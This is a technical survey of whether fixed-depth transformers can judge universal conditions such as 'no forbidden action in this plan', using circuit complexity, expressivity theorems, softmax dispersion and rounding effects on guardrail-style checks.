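# Can fixed-depth transformers reliably judge that no exception exists?

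## Conditions with no exceptions, and what a fixed-depth transformer is

A universal condition is a statement that is true only if every member of some collection passes a test. "All the doors are locked" and "no ingredient in this recipe contains nuts" are universal conditions. Logicians write them as ∀x ∈ D, P(x), or "for all x in D, P(x)", where D is the collection, called the domain, and P is the test. A member of the domain that fails the test is an exception.

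Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all of today's large language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a one-line question goes through as many layers as a whole book does. People now ask these models to judge universal conditions, such as whether a program has no security holes or whether a plan is safe to carry out. It isn't obvious that a network with a fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of any length, and it is even less obvious that trained models do it reliably.

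"For all x in D, P(x)" is logically equivalent to "there is no x in D that fails P". The negative wording makes it easier to see that refuting the claim can take less work than confirming it. If the claim is that all 1,000 doors are locked, one unlocked door refutes it, and whoever finds that door can stop looking. Confirming the claim requires checking every door, since the last one could be unlocked even if the other 999 are locked. A verdict that no exception exists when one does is a missed exception, and a verdict that one exists when none does is a false alarm.

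Whether the condition holds also depends on what the domain contains. "All the doors are locked" may be true of the ground floor but false of the whole building. If the domain is empty, the condition counts as true because nothing in it can fail. This convention matters in software, where a check on every item in a list will pass if a bug has emptied the list.

### An agent with a list of actions and a list of rules

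Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's database, and the disk is nearly full. The agent has four candidate actions: delete old backups, move customer records to an outside server, buy a bigger disk, or compress the logs. It must not delete backups, send customer data outside the company, or spend money without approval. An action is safe if it breaks none of these three rules.

The agent must now judge whether "no safe action remains". This is a universal condition over the list of actions, true only if every action breaks at least one rule. Here the condition is false. The first three actions each break a rule, but compressing the logs breaks none, so this safe action is the exception. If log compression were removed from the list, the condition would become true.

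"Not every action is safe" is easily confused with "no action is safe", but it is much weaker. It is true if even one action on the list is forbidden, whereas "no action is safe" is true only if all of them are.

"This plan is safe" is also a universal condition. It holds if, for every pair of a step and a rule, the step does not break the rule, so an exception is a violation. An agent that misses a violation approves an unsafe plan, whereas one that overlooks log compression may give up for no reason, or may decide that everything is forbidden and pick the least bad option.

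All of this assumes that the lists are given and that each action is judged by itself. If "safe" also means that nothing terrible can follow, the judgment can take far more computation.

### What happens inside a transformer

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a survey for complexity theorists, describes a transformer as a network that takes in a string of n tokens, which in practice are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a vector that depends on the token to one that depends on its position in the string. Each layer then takes in n vectors and puts out n new ones, in two steps.

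In the attention step, the network multiplies the vector at each position i by three matrices, whose entries training has set, and so obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes:

- a score for each pair of positions, sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d′, where d′ is the length of the query and key vectors;
- an attention weight, αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ));
- a weighted average of the values, αᵢ₁v₁ + … + αᵢₙvₙ, which one more matrix maps back to a vector of d numbers.

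The middle formula is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. With four positions and scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the top position receives a weight of about 0.71 and each of the others about 0.10. In exact arithmetic, no position gets a weight of zero. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then adds their outputs to the vector already at position i.

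The feed-forward step works on each position separately. It computes W₂ max(0, W₁y + b₁) + b₂ from the vector y at that position and adds the result to y. The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂ also come from training. Only attention moves information between positions. A feed-forward step can therefore help test whether one item meets a universal condition, but the transformer needs attention to bring the results of many tests together.

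In language models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, a restriction Kolaitis and Sengupta call future masking. Only the last position's vector can then depend on the entire input, and the network computes its output from that vector. For a yes-or-no verdict, the network projects the vector to a single number, converts that number to a probability, and accepts if the probability is at least one half.

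### Why the depth stays fixed

The trained matrices belong to the layers, and a longer input needs no additional matrices because the network applies the same ones at more positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore treat the number of layers as a constant of the network, while the input length n is not a network parameter. Doubling the list of candidate actions increases the amount of parallel work but not the number of successive steps.

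A single pass is one run of the input through all the layers, with no intermediate text. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate tokens, each of which joins the input for the next pass. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a longer input makes the computation wider, but only producing a token and feeding it back makes it deeper.

Their experiments show the limit directly. The task was to combine a sequence of elements from a group of 60, which is like turning an object through a series of rotations and naming its final orientation. Order matters, so the obvious method is to keep a running result. He and colleagues trained small transformers to do this in a single pass, and supplied the correct running result at every position during training. Networks with 2 layers kept track for only about 8 rotations, those with 4 layers for about 30, and those with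 8 layers for about 110. Models that wrote out the running result as a chain of thought were right every time, at every length up to the maximum of 128.

Extra tokens do not help if they contain no intermediate results. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among 60 orientations. Accuracy was also at chance when the chain recorded only some of the intermediate results. In their analysis, any fixed number of passes has the same kind of limit as one pass, so the chain has to grow with the input to escape it.

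Checking a list of actions against a list of rules has no such built-in order, so these results don't show that a single pass must fail at it, though they do show what kind of resource a single pass lacks. Some deployed systems answer in a single pass. He and colleagues discuss one called Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. It returns a probability for each possible answer without writing a chain. Its intended uses include guardrails, the filters that decide whether a request or an action may go ahead.

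### Gates, circuits and two classes of problems

Theorists compare transformers with circuits to say precisely what a fixed number of steps can do. A circuit takes in bits and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. (*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) uses "at least half" instead, which makes no real difference because "at least half are 1" is the negation of "more than half are 0".) In these circuits, every gate except NOT may have any number of inputs. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates.

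The database agent's question, whether no safe action remains, can be written as a small circuit. Each pair of an action and a rule has one input bit, which is 1 if the action breaks the rule, so four actions and three rules give twelve bits. Each action has an OR gate that takes its three bits and outputs 1 if the action is forbidden. A single AND gate takes the outputs of the four OR gates. The OR gates for deleting backups, moving records and buying a disk output 1, but the gate for compressing logs outputs 0, so the AND gate outputs 0, which means a safe action remains. With 1,000 actions and 50 rules, the circuit has 50,000 input bits and 1,001 gates, but its depth is still 2.

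Checking "This plan is safe" takes an even simpler circuit. One OR gate combines the bits for every step and every rule, and a NOT gate flips the result. Checking whether most of the candidate actions are forbidden would require a majority gate in place of the AND gate in the first circuit.

These circuits take as input bits that already record whether an action breaks a rule. For a rule like "do nothing that would embarrass the company", determining that bit's value may be most of the difficulty.

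A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem whose inputs vary in length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. AC0 is the class of problems that such families can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, constant depth and polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. TC0 also allows majority gates. It is strictly larger than AC0, because AC0 circuits provably cannot compute majority.

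These gates closely match the language of logic. "For all positions" corresponds to a large AND, and "there is a position" to a large OR. Strobl and colleagues give the example of a formula stating that every *a* comes before every *b*. This is a universal condition over pairs of positions, and any *a* after a *b* is an exception. Formulas of this sort, with a little added arithmetic on positions, define exactly the problems in AC0, under a technical condition on how easy the circuits are to construct.

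Constant-depth circuits can simulate a constant-depth transformer because it performs only a constant number of attention operations, each a weighted average that such circuits can simulate. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), a single pass stays within AC0 if the network stores each number in a constant number of bits, and within TC0 if the number of bits may grow with the input.

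That is an upper bound, and it is harder to say which problems lie beyond it. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody has ruled out that TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time, however unlikely that seems. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) adds that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. A claim that no single pass can solve some problem at every length is therefore usually conditional. For example, composing permutations of five objects, a close relative of the rotation task, lies outside TC0 only if TC0 is smaller than a class named NC1, as most theorists believe. The many AI-generated proofs of 2026 had not changed this by late November. Anthropic had just released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026),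 on the blog Computational Complexity, that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Several limits on AC0, however, have unconditional proofs.

### Four senses of "can"

A claim that transformers can or cannot judge that no exception exists may be about whether suitable weights exist, how strong a signal is, what training produces, or how a product behaves. People often switch between these meanings.

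A condition is expressible in principle if there is some setting of the weights with which the network gives the right answer on inputs of every length. "Every length" invites the objection that real models have a maximum input, however large. Strobl and colleagues reply that the maximum keeps growing, and that fixing one would make every problem finite and erase most of the distinctions between classes. I think that is right as a defence of the mathematics, 

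but it leaves the practical question open: a network that fails at some enormous length may be perfectly good at the lengths people use, as the 8-layer networks were on sequences of up to about 110 rotations.

A network is robust at a given input length and numerical precision if a single exception still makes a large enough difference to change the answer. Expressibility does not guarantee this, because weights that work in exact arithmetic may depend on differences that rounding destroys. Strobl and colleagues cite an extreme case in which, with a constant number of bits, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a long enough string has attention weights that all round to zero.

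Learnability with length generalization means that a model can learn from training to be right on inputs longer than any it saw. This matters here because a model trained on lists of 50 items will eventually be given a list of 5,000. Training may never find good weights, even if they exist and are robust. The standard example is parity, the problem of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Strobl and colleagues list a 2022 construction that lets a softmax transformer solve parity, and a 2020 experiment in which transformers failed to learn it on strings of 2 to 50 bits. He and colleagues found the same gap with a different group of 60 elements. Constant-depth circuits can solve that version of their task perfectly, but their single-pass models scored about one in four at length 128 because training did not find the method.

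Finally, a small network's success on the one task it was trained for is weak evidence that a deployed general-purpose model will be reliable when it meets that task in ordinary prose. He et al. described the rotation task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, and let it write a chain of thought. It named the right orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% of the time after eight. Their small models, trained specifically for the task, solved it perfectly at 128 rotations.

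A checker for a universal condition can also have high accuracy while making the most important error, missing an exception. If one plan in a thousand contains a forbidden step, a checker that approves every plan is right 99.9% of the time and misses every exception. Measuring reliability requires separate rates for missed exceptions and false alarms at each input length of interest.

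## Which universal conditions a single pass can express

A transformer can express a condition if suitable weights exist, even if they are chosen by hand. For a plain "no exception" condition, the weights are easy to write down, and one attention head is enough.

### One head that detects an exception

Suppose the database agent proposes a plan of eight actions, and the sixth is to delete old backups. The condition to test is "no action in this plan is forbidden". Assume that an earlier layer has put a flag in each action's vector, equal to 1 if the action is forbidden and 0 otherwise.

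If the head's query and key matrices are zero, every score is 0, so softmax gives each of the eight positions a weight of 1/8. If each position's value is its flag, the head outputs the average of the flags, which is 1/8 for this plan and exactly 0 for a plan with no forbidden action. The next step only has to test whether the average is above 0.

The output of a feed-forward step changes gradually with its input, so it cannot jump at exactly 0. The network therefore needs a threshold between 0 and the smallest positive average, which is 1/n for a list of n items. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, use the midpoint, 1/(2n). This threshold is 1/16 for eight actions and shrinks as the list gets longer, but the trained weights stay the same.

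Chiang, Cholak and Pillay (2023), in *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders*, avoid a moving threshold by placing a special marker before the list. The marker has a flag of 0 but carries a 1 in a second coordinate of its value, where every action has a 0. With eight actions, c of them forbidden, the head outputs two averages, c/9 and 1/9. Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives (2c − 1)/9, which is −1/9 when c is 0 and +1/9 when c is 1. With n actions the result is (2c − 1)/(n + 1), which has the right sign for every n, so one fixed set of weights works at every length in exact arithmetic. However, the margin shrinks as the list grows, which matters a great deal when numbers are rounded or noisy.

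Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, in which a head reads only the position with the highest score. Here the head scores forbidden actions 1 and all others 0, then reads the flag at the selected position. In the example, it reads the sixth action's flag and outputs 1. If nothing is forbidden, all eight positions tie, and the head outputs 0 whichever one the tie-breaking rule selects, because every flag is 0. The output is therefore 1 or 0 at every length, and the margin doesn't shrink. Averaging hard attention, which splits the weight evenly among tied positions, gives the same two outputs here. Softmax can imitate hard attention if the scores are far enough apart, but Merrill and Sabharwal note that for any fixed setting the imitation fails on long enough inputs.

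### Confirming absence costs no more than finding

It is a common complaint that transformers can find things in a text but cannot confirm that something is absent. As a claim about expressibility, this is wrong. Take any network that correctly answers "is there a forbidden action in this plan?" Reverse the sign of the projection that yields its verdict, and the network answers "is this plan free of forbidden actions?", correctly on exactly the same inputs. The change needs no additional layers, heads or precision. (A projection of exactly 0 would need separate treatment, but 2c − 1 is never 0.)

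The same symmetry holds for conditions within a longer computation. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) define "for every earlier position, φ" as "there is no earlier position where φ fails". Merrill and Sabharwal use one head for both quantifiers. The head computes the fraction of positions where φ holds, and the network compares that fraction with 1/(2n) for "there exists" and with (2n − 1)/(2n) for "for all". The complexity classes that describe these transformers are closed under negation, meaning that a class containing a condition also contains its negation. AC0 and TC0 have this property because their circuits include NOT gates.

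Unlike a person checking doors, a single pass cannot stop at the first exception, so refuting a universal condition takes as much computation as confirming it.

Two problems are separate from what a transformer can express. First, the complaint may still be true of trained models. Training might produce a detector that is good at one kind of case and poor at the other, and a test in which the sought item is always present would never reveal its false alarms. Second, a user can check whether a reported exception is real, but has nothing to check after a verdict of "none".

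### What the exact theorems assume

Several theorems establish exactly which conditions some idealised transformer can express. Their results differ because they rest on different assumptions about attention, rounding and order.

Strobl and colleagues report that masked hard-attention transformers without positional information recognise exactly the languages definable in first-order logic with order. In these transformers, each position attends only to earlier positions, and each head reads the rightmost of the top-scoring ones. The logic's formulas are built from statements such as "position x holds an approval" and "x comes before y", with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". The languages it defines are the star-free languages, the sets of strings describable by union, concatenation and complement, without an operator for "repeat any number of times". These transformers can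 therefore express universal conditions with any fixed combination of quantifiers, provided the innermost tests concern only symbols and their order.

**Soft attention with fixed precision.** Li and Cotterell study transformers that use softmax attention, store every number in a fixed number of bits, omit positional encodings, and let each position attend only to earlier ones. These transformers are exactly as expressive as a small temporal logic whose only temporal operator is ◇ψ, meaning "ψ was true at some earlier position". Even this weak logic can express the basic universal condition, since "no action so far was forbidden" is ¬◇(forbidden).

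The proof has to deal with the fact that, with fixed precision, only a bounded number of attention weights can be non-zero. Li and Cotterell give every non-exception a score so low that its weight is exactly zero, so the head divides its attention among the exceptions. A lone exception gets all of the weight. If there are too many exceptions, each one's weight rounds to zero and the head outputs 0, as if there were none. A second layer fixes this by attending only to exceptions at which the first head correctly detected an earlier exception. Only a bounded number of positions qualify, so their weights do not round to zero.

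Their example takes the extreme case of a head that can spread its attention over one position at most:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception at this position | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of the first head ("an earlier exception exists") | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exception here and first head outputs 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the second head | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
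| Either head outputs 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head is wrong at positions 4 and 5, which each have two earlier exceptions. Combining the two heads gives the right answer at every position.

Chiang and colleagues relate transformers without masking, whose positional encodings are periodic waves, to a logic called FOC[+;MOD]. This logic can count the positions that meet a test, add and compare the counts, and test, for example, whether a position is odd or even. It cannot express that one position comes before another. "There exists" becomes "the count is above 0", and "for all" becomes "the count equals the number of positions". Transformers with fixed precision can express nothing outside this logic, while those with arbitrary precision can express everything in it.

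Merrill and Sabharwal pad the input with blank tokens, as many as some fixed power of its length. With averaging hard attention and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, fixed-depth transformers then recognise exactly the problems in the version of TC0 whose circuits are very easy to construct. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* extends this equivalence to softmax attention, with a slightly looser rule for constructing the circuits. It allows a separate network for each input length, as long as a simple program can generate them all. A deployed model uses one set of weights for every length, and it is still unclear whether softmax attention can simulate averaging hard attention under that restriction.

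A list that contains only approvals and payments is enough to tell these four settings apart:

| Condition | Hard attention, masked | Soft attention, fixed precision, masked | FOC[+;MOD] | Padded, growing precision (TC0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No item is a payment | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Every approval comes before every payment | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Every payment has a later approval | yes | no | no | yes |
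| At no point have payments outnumbered approvals | no | no | no | yes |
| Payments do not outnumber approvals overall | no | no | yes | yes |

Every row except the last is a universal condition. The basic one, in the top row, is within every class. Expressing the others depends on whether the setting lets the network use order, count, or do both.

A short proof shows that FOC[+;MOD] cannot express some conditions on order, such as "every approval comes before every payment". Any one formula uses finitely many periods, so it treats positions p and p + M alike, where M is the product of those periods. In a list of M approvals followed by M payments, swapping the first item with item M + 1 therefore leaves the formula's truth value unchanged. But the original list meets the condition and the swapped list does not. Chiang and colleagues use this argument for strings of 0s followed by 1s.

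Rounding explains the last row. Chiang and colleagues assume that the network computes averages exactly and rounds them afterwards, which keeps counting within the bound. Li and Cotterell round the attention weights themselves, and no network with rounded weights can compare counts at every length. Li and Cotterell also find that, with fixed precision, a hard-attention head that picks the rightmost match is strictly more expressive than softmax, because it can retrieve the most recent item, whereas softmax blends all the matches.

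One of their assumptions, that a position cannot attend to itself, overstates the power of ordinary language models, where it can. Li and Cotterell prove that, without positional encodings, this common form of masking is strictly weaker than the kind that excludes the current position. If a string begins with the same symbol twice, the first two positions attend only to that symbol and get identical vectors in every layer, so the network cannot tell "begins with one b" from "begins with two". Positional encodings would distinguish the two positions, but the exact power that the usual encodings add is unknown.

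### Training on the lone-exception task

Li and Cotterell also trained networks on twelve small tasks, five that their logic can express and seven that it can't. Each network had 5 layers and vectors of length 64. They trained it on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested whether it could classify strings of 41 to 500. They ran each task 15 times, with five random seeds and three learning rates, and counted it as a success if any run reached 100% accuracy.

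One of the twelve tasks, deciding whether a string contains an *a*, is almost exactly this report's question. Each string that contained an *a* had only one, so the network had to detect a single exception among up to 499 other symbols. The best run classified every string correctly. Average accuracy over all runs was 88.8%, the lowest of the five tasks inside the logic. Training can therefore find suitable weights, but often doesn't. The accuracies combine missed exceptions with false alarms, so they don't show which error the weaker runs made.

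Two universal conditions of the same form can differ in whether the logic can express them, because it has an operator for "earlier" but none for "later". For a list of approvals and payments, "every payment has an earlier approval" holds if the list is empty or begins with an approval. The logic can express beginning with a given symbol, and the networks averaged 99.4% on that task. "Every payment has a later approval" holds if the list is empty or ends with an approval. The logic has no way to express ending with a given symbol, and no run scored above 64.8% on that task.

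On the seven tasks outside the logic, the best runs scored between 52.1% and 90.0%. These scores fit the theorem, but the theorem may not explain them, because its limit comes from attention weights that round to zero, and the test strings were too short for that to happen in 32-bit arithmetic. At these lengths, it is hard to tell whether the transformers lacked expressive power or training failed to find suitable weights. LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, reached 100% on every task in at least one run, so the training data were sufficient to learn the rules.

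### When one quantifier sits inside another

"No safe action remains" is harder to check if the input lists actions and rules separately and the network has to match them. The condition is then "for every action, there is a rule that blocks it", which puts a "there exists" inside a "for all".

Two attention layers can check whether every action is blocked by some rule, if a query and a key can test whether a given rule blocks a given action. In the first layer, each action's position attends to the rules and detects whether any of them blocks that action. In the next layer, the last position attends to the actions and detects whether any is unblocked. With future masking, this method also requires the rules to come before the actions, because an action's position cannot attend to later rules.

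Merrill and Sabharwal's padding lemma gives the general method, which covers every formula of first-order logic extended with a quantifier for majorities of pairs. If a formula uses k variables and its operations are nested ℓ deep, a transformer with ℓ layers can evaluate it on an input of length n, given nᵏ blank padding tokens. The number of layers therefore doesn't depend on the input length.

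Take eight actions at positions 1 to 8 and three rules at positions 9 to 11. The formula has two variables, i for an action and j for a rule, so the input gets 11² = 121 blanks, one for each pair of positions. The evaluation then goes as follows:

1. Each blank works out its own pair (i, j) by dividing its index by 11 and taking the quotient and the remainder.
2. It retrieves the tokens at positions i and j by attention. The feed-forward step then records whether j is a rule that blocks i. If action 6 is "delete old backups" and rule 9 forbids that, blank (6, 9) stores "true".
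3. To evaluate "there is a rule j", each blank attends evenly to the 11 blanks with the same i. For action 6 the fraction of "true" is 1/11, which is above the threshold of 1/22, so some rule blocks action 6.
4. A feed-forward step forms "if i is an action, some rule blocks it". This is automatically true at the three positions that hold rules.
5. To evaluate "for every i", each blank attends evenly to the 11 blanks that differ only in i. If every action is blocked, the fraction is 1. If one action is safe, it is 10/11, which is below the threshold of 21/22, so the network reports that a safe action remains.

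With 1,000 actions and 50 rules, the number of layers stays the same, but the number of blanks rises to 1,050², or about 1.1 million. That is impractical, but the lemma is still useful because it shows which resource each part of a condition uses and covers any fixed pattern of quantifiers, however they alternate. It also holds under future masking, because the blanks can hold successive copies of the computation, with each copy attending to the one before it, which gives every position access to the whole input.

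The lemma is consistent with the failure of filler tokens on the rotation task, since filler tokens allow more tests in parallel but no more sequential steps.

### Pairs and triples

Many safety conditions concern combinations, such as the condition that no two actions in a plan conflict or that no three purchases together exceed a limit. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) compares pairs and triples using two artificial tasks. In both, the input is a list of N whole numbers. In Match2, the network must report for each number whether adding some number on the list to it gives a multiple of a given number M. In Match3, it must report whether adding some two numbers on the list gives a multiple of M. With M = 12, the numbers 3 and 9 form a matching pair, and 3, 4 and 5 form a matching triple.

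Sanford and colleagues prove that a single attention head, with feed-forward steps before and after it, can compute Match2. Trigonometry shows why pairs are easy. Turn each number x into the angle θ = 2πx/M. The sum of two numbers is a multiple of M exactly when cos(θ₁ + θ₂) reaches its maximum of 1, and

cos(θ₁ + θ₂) = cos θ₁ cos θ₂ − sin θ₁ sin θ₂.

The right-hand side is the dot product of a query (cos θ₁, −sin θ₁) and a key (cos θ₂, sin θ₂). An attention score can therefore test a pair directly, and a head with sharp enough scores attends to the partner if there is one.

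An attention score involves only two positions, so there is no equally direct test for a triple. Sanford and colleagues prove that one layer cannot compute Match3 unless its number of heads or the length of its vectors grows as a power of N. The proof is unconditional. It is based on how much information a layer can pass between parts of the input, so it applies even if the feed-forward steps can compute any function. The limit is realistic because input lengths have grown much faster than attention heads. GPT-3, for instance, took 2,048 tokens, and each head worked with vectors of length 128.

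They only conjecture that the limit persists for deeper networks. They also found that an ordinary transformer can solve the task efficiently if the members of a triple are close together, or if the input contains hints about which numbers belong together. They suspect that most triples in language, such as a subject with its verb and object, meet one of these conditions. Triples in a plan might not, because three purchases that together break a budget could be anywhere in the plan and have nothing else in common.

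The padding lemma doesn't contradict the conjecture, because it requires a longer input to handle triples. A formula that compares three positions at once needs n³ blanks, which is a billion for a list of 1,000 items.

Negation again makes no difference to the difficulty. "No three items match" is exactly as hard for these networks as "some three items match", because the difficulty comes from the number of items the test must compare at once.

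### Layers and the order of events

Conditions about the order of events can require more layers even when the input has only two symbols. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, prove this for transformers that round everything except the sums inside attention. With k layers, such a transformer can express exactly the conditions that counting formulas with counts nested k deep can express. These formulas correspond to programs in C-RASP, a small programming language for counting and comparing.

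"No action is forbidden" can be checked by counting the forbidden actions and confirming that there are 0. "At no point have payments outnumbered approvals" needs two levels of counting. The first counts payments and approvals up to each position, and the second counts the positions where payments are ahead and confirms that there are 0. Neither masked setting in the table above can express this condition, but two layers can if attention keeps its sums exact. Auditors and programmers often check conditions like this, such as that an account never goes below zero or that a program never releases a lock it does not hold.

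The theorem about depth uses strings of alternating blocks of *a*s and *b*s. Lₖ is the set of such strings with k blocks, starting with *a*s, so a string in L₃ has some *a*s, then some *b*s, then some *a*s. Yang and colleagues prove that k + 1 layers can recognise Lₖ₊₁ but k layers cannot. The proof removes one level of counting at a time until only one remains. A single level depends only on totals, so shuffling the middle of a string does not change the result. The formula would therefore have to give the same result for two strings with different numbers of blocks.

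They then trained transformers to predict, at each position, which symbols could come next. For this easier version of the task, the theory implies that k layers are enough for Lₖ₊₂ but not for Lₖ₊₃. Training strings had 201 to 250 symbols and test strings up to 400, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. One layer scored 100% on L₃ and 22% on L₄. Two layers scored 100% on L₄ and 51% on L₅, and three scored 100% on L₅ and 37% on L₆. The predicted boundary is clear in these shallow networks but less clear in deeper ones. Ten layers should be enough for L₁₂, but the trained network reached only 62%.

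These networks had no positional encodings. The hierarchy still holds in theory with common encodings, though for a different family of strings. Yang and colleagues expect that its limits would then appear only on extremely long inputs.

### What fixed depth rules out

For any fixed number of blocks, a deep enough transformer exists. Likewise, a formula fixed in advance has a fixed depth of nested quantifiers, and the padding lemma gives a network for it. Fixed depth becomes an obstacle when the nesting is part of the input and can grow without limit.

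Suppose the prompt contains a company policy as well as a plan. The policy might allow a transfer if "the client has agreed and either the data are encrypted or the recipient is a subsidiary that has passed an audit". Applying such a policy to one action means evaluating a Boolean formula, in which "and", "or" and "not" can be nested to any depth. According to Strobl and colleagues, this problem is complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with gates of at most two inputs and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. "Complete" means that the problem is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be translated into it very simply. If transformers with fixed depth and logarithmic precision could evaluate every formula in a single pass, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. The claim that they can't therefore depends, like the limit on composing permutations,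 on the unproved belief that the two classes differ.

Deep nesting alone doesn't make a formula hard. For example, a rule may apply unless an exception does, which applies unless a second exception does, and so on in a single chain. The answer depends on the position of the first clause whose own condition is false, counting the rule as clause one. The rule applies if that position is even and doesn't apply if it is odd. A network that can distinguish odd positions from even ones can therefore evaluate the chain in a fixed number of steps. The hard formulas branch, so that the value of one part depends on several others that are themselves deeply nested.

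Even for these conditions, the depth required grows slowly. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded transformer can evaluate arbitrary Boolean formulas if it repeats a block of layers a number of times proportional to log n, where n is the input length. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, and that of a million is about 20. A formula too long for any hundred-layer network to evaluate could therefore be far longer than any real policy, but the theorem doesn't give the constants needed to determine whether it would be. A transformer can also perform more successive steps by writing out intermediate results.

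Particular kinds of transformer cannot express some other universal conditions, and the proofs do not rely on any conjecture. Strobl and colleagues report a proof that transformers with leftmost-hard attention cannot recognise balanced brackets, where closing brackets must never outnumber opening ones at any point and the totals must be equal at the end. Networks with constant precision cannot recognise them at every length either, because balanced brackets are outside AC0.

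A 2025 result by Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu, which Yang and colleagues discuss, also sets an unconditional limit on chains of lookups. Suppose a file may be deleted only if its owner's manager has clearance. The checker must look up the owner, then the manager, then the clearance, and each lookup depends on the one before. To compose k + 1 such lookups, a transformer with k layers needs vectors whose width grows as a power of the input length, which is impractical. With one more layer, the width only has to grow as a modest power of the logarithm of the input length. A deep enough network can therefore express the condition "every file in this plan passes the check" when the number of lookups is fixed. If the chain of managers can be as long as the input, no fixed number of layers is enough by this method.

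## How softmax attention weakens a lone exception in a long list

The equal-attention head in the previous section can distinguish a clean list from one with a single exception at any length, but only in exact arithmetic. Real networks round their numbers and store many other signals in the same vectors, so the head's outputs for the two lists must differ by enough to detect.

### A gap of 1/n

For a plan of n actions, the equal-attention head outputs 0 if all are permitted and 1/n if exactly one is forbidden. The gap is 0.1 for ten actions, 0.001 for a thousand and 0.00001 for a hundred thousand.

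Later layers have to magnify this gap roughly n times to turn it into opposite verdicts. A network trained on lists of 50 items needs to magnify gaps of 0.02. On a list of 5,000 items, the gap is a hundred times smaller, but the network still uses the weights it learned on lists of 50.

Questions about proportions are usually easier for softmax attention. If 60% of the actions in one plan are forbidden and 40% in another, the averages differ by 0.2 however long the plans are. A single item can decide a question about proportions only when there is a near tie, but it can decide whether a universal condition holds in a list of any length.

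### What rounding does to the gap

Many language models compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about eight significant binary digits. Its values are much closer together near 0 than near 1, so 0 and 0.00001 remain distinct. The network can preserve this difference by storing it in a coordinate that holds nothing else.

But the next bfloat16 number above 1 is 1 + 1/128. If the network adds the head's output to a coordinate that already holds a 1, the sum rounds to 1 for any plan with more than 256 actions, so the result is the same as if there were no exception. A head that averages "passes the test" flags must distinguish 1 from 1 − 1/n, and these round to the same bfloat16 number above 512 actions. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1/n to 1 works up to about 17 million actions.

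Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, found a loss of this kind in the models of the time. They proved that if positional information fades with distance, repeating the last token of a long sequence barely changes the final vector. Once the change is smaller than the rounding error, the network has to give the same answer for both sequences. In Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, strings of one repeated digit came close to that point at about 50 digits. Varying the digits delayed this, and in a copying task a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct.

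They also gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a string of 1s with a single 0 at the end and asked for the last digit. The model began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the 0 came first. With future masking, an early token can reach the last position by many routes through the tokens in between, while the last token has only its own position. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 also helped a lot, which suggests that the 0 was still recoverable and that the model had been giving it too little weight. Both models are long out of date, so the lengths at which they failed are only of historical interest.

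### The dispersion lemma

An attention head can give a forbidden action a higher score than the rest of the list, and softmax will then give that action more weight. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on this extra weight.

If all n scores lie between m and M, with spread δ = M − m, then every attention weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n.

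In the softmax formula, the numerator is at most e^M and the denominator is at least n·e^m, so the weight is at most e^M/(n·e^m) = e^δ/n. Swapping m and M gives the lower bound.

If δ stays the same as the list grows, every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, including the exception's. A network could prevent this by making δ grow with n, but Veličković and colleagues prove that a standard transformer with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary cannot do so indefinitely. Its input vectors all lie in a bounded region. Each feed-forward step is continuous, so it maps one closed and bounded region to another, and attention takes averages, which stay within the range of the values averaged. After a fixed number of layers, the queries and keys therefore still have a bound that doesn't depend on n, and so do the scores. The argument also covers positional encodings whose values stay bounded.

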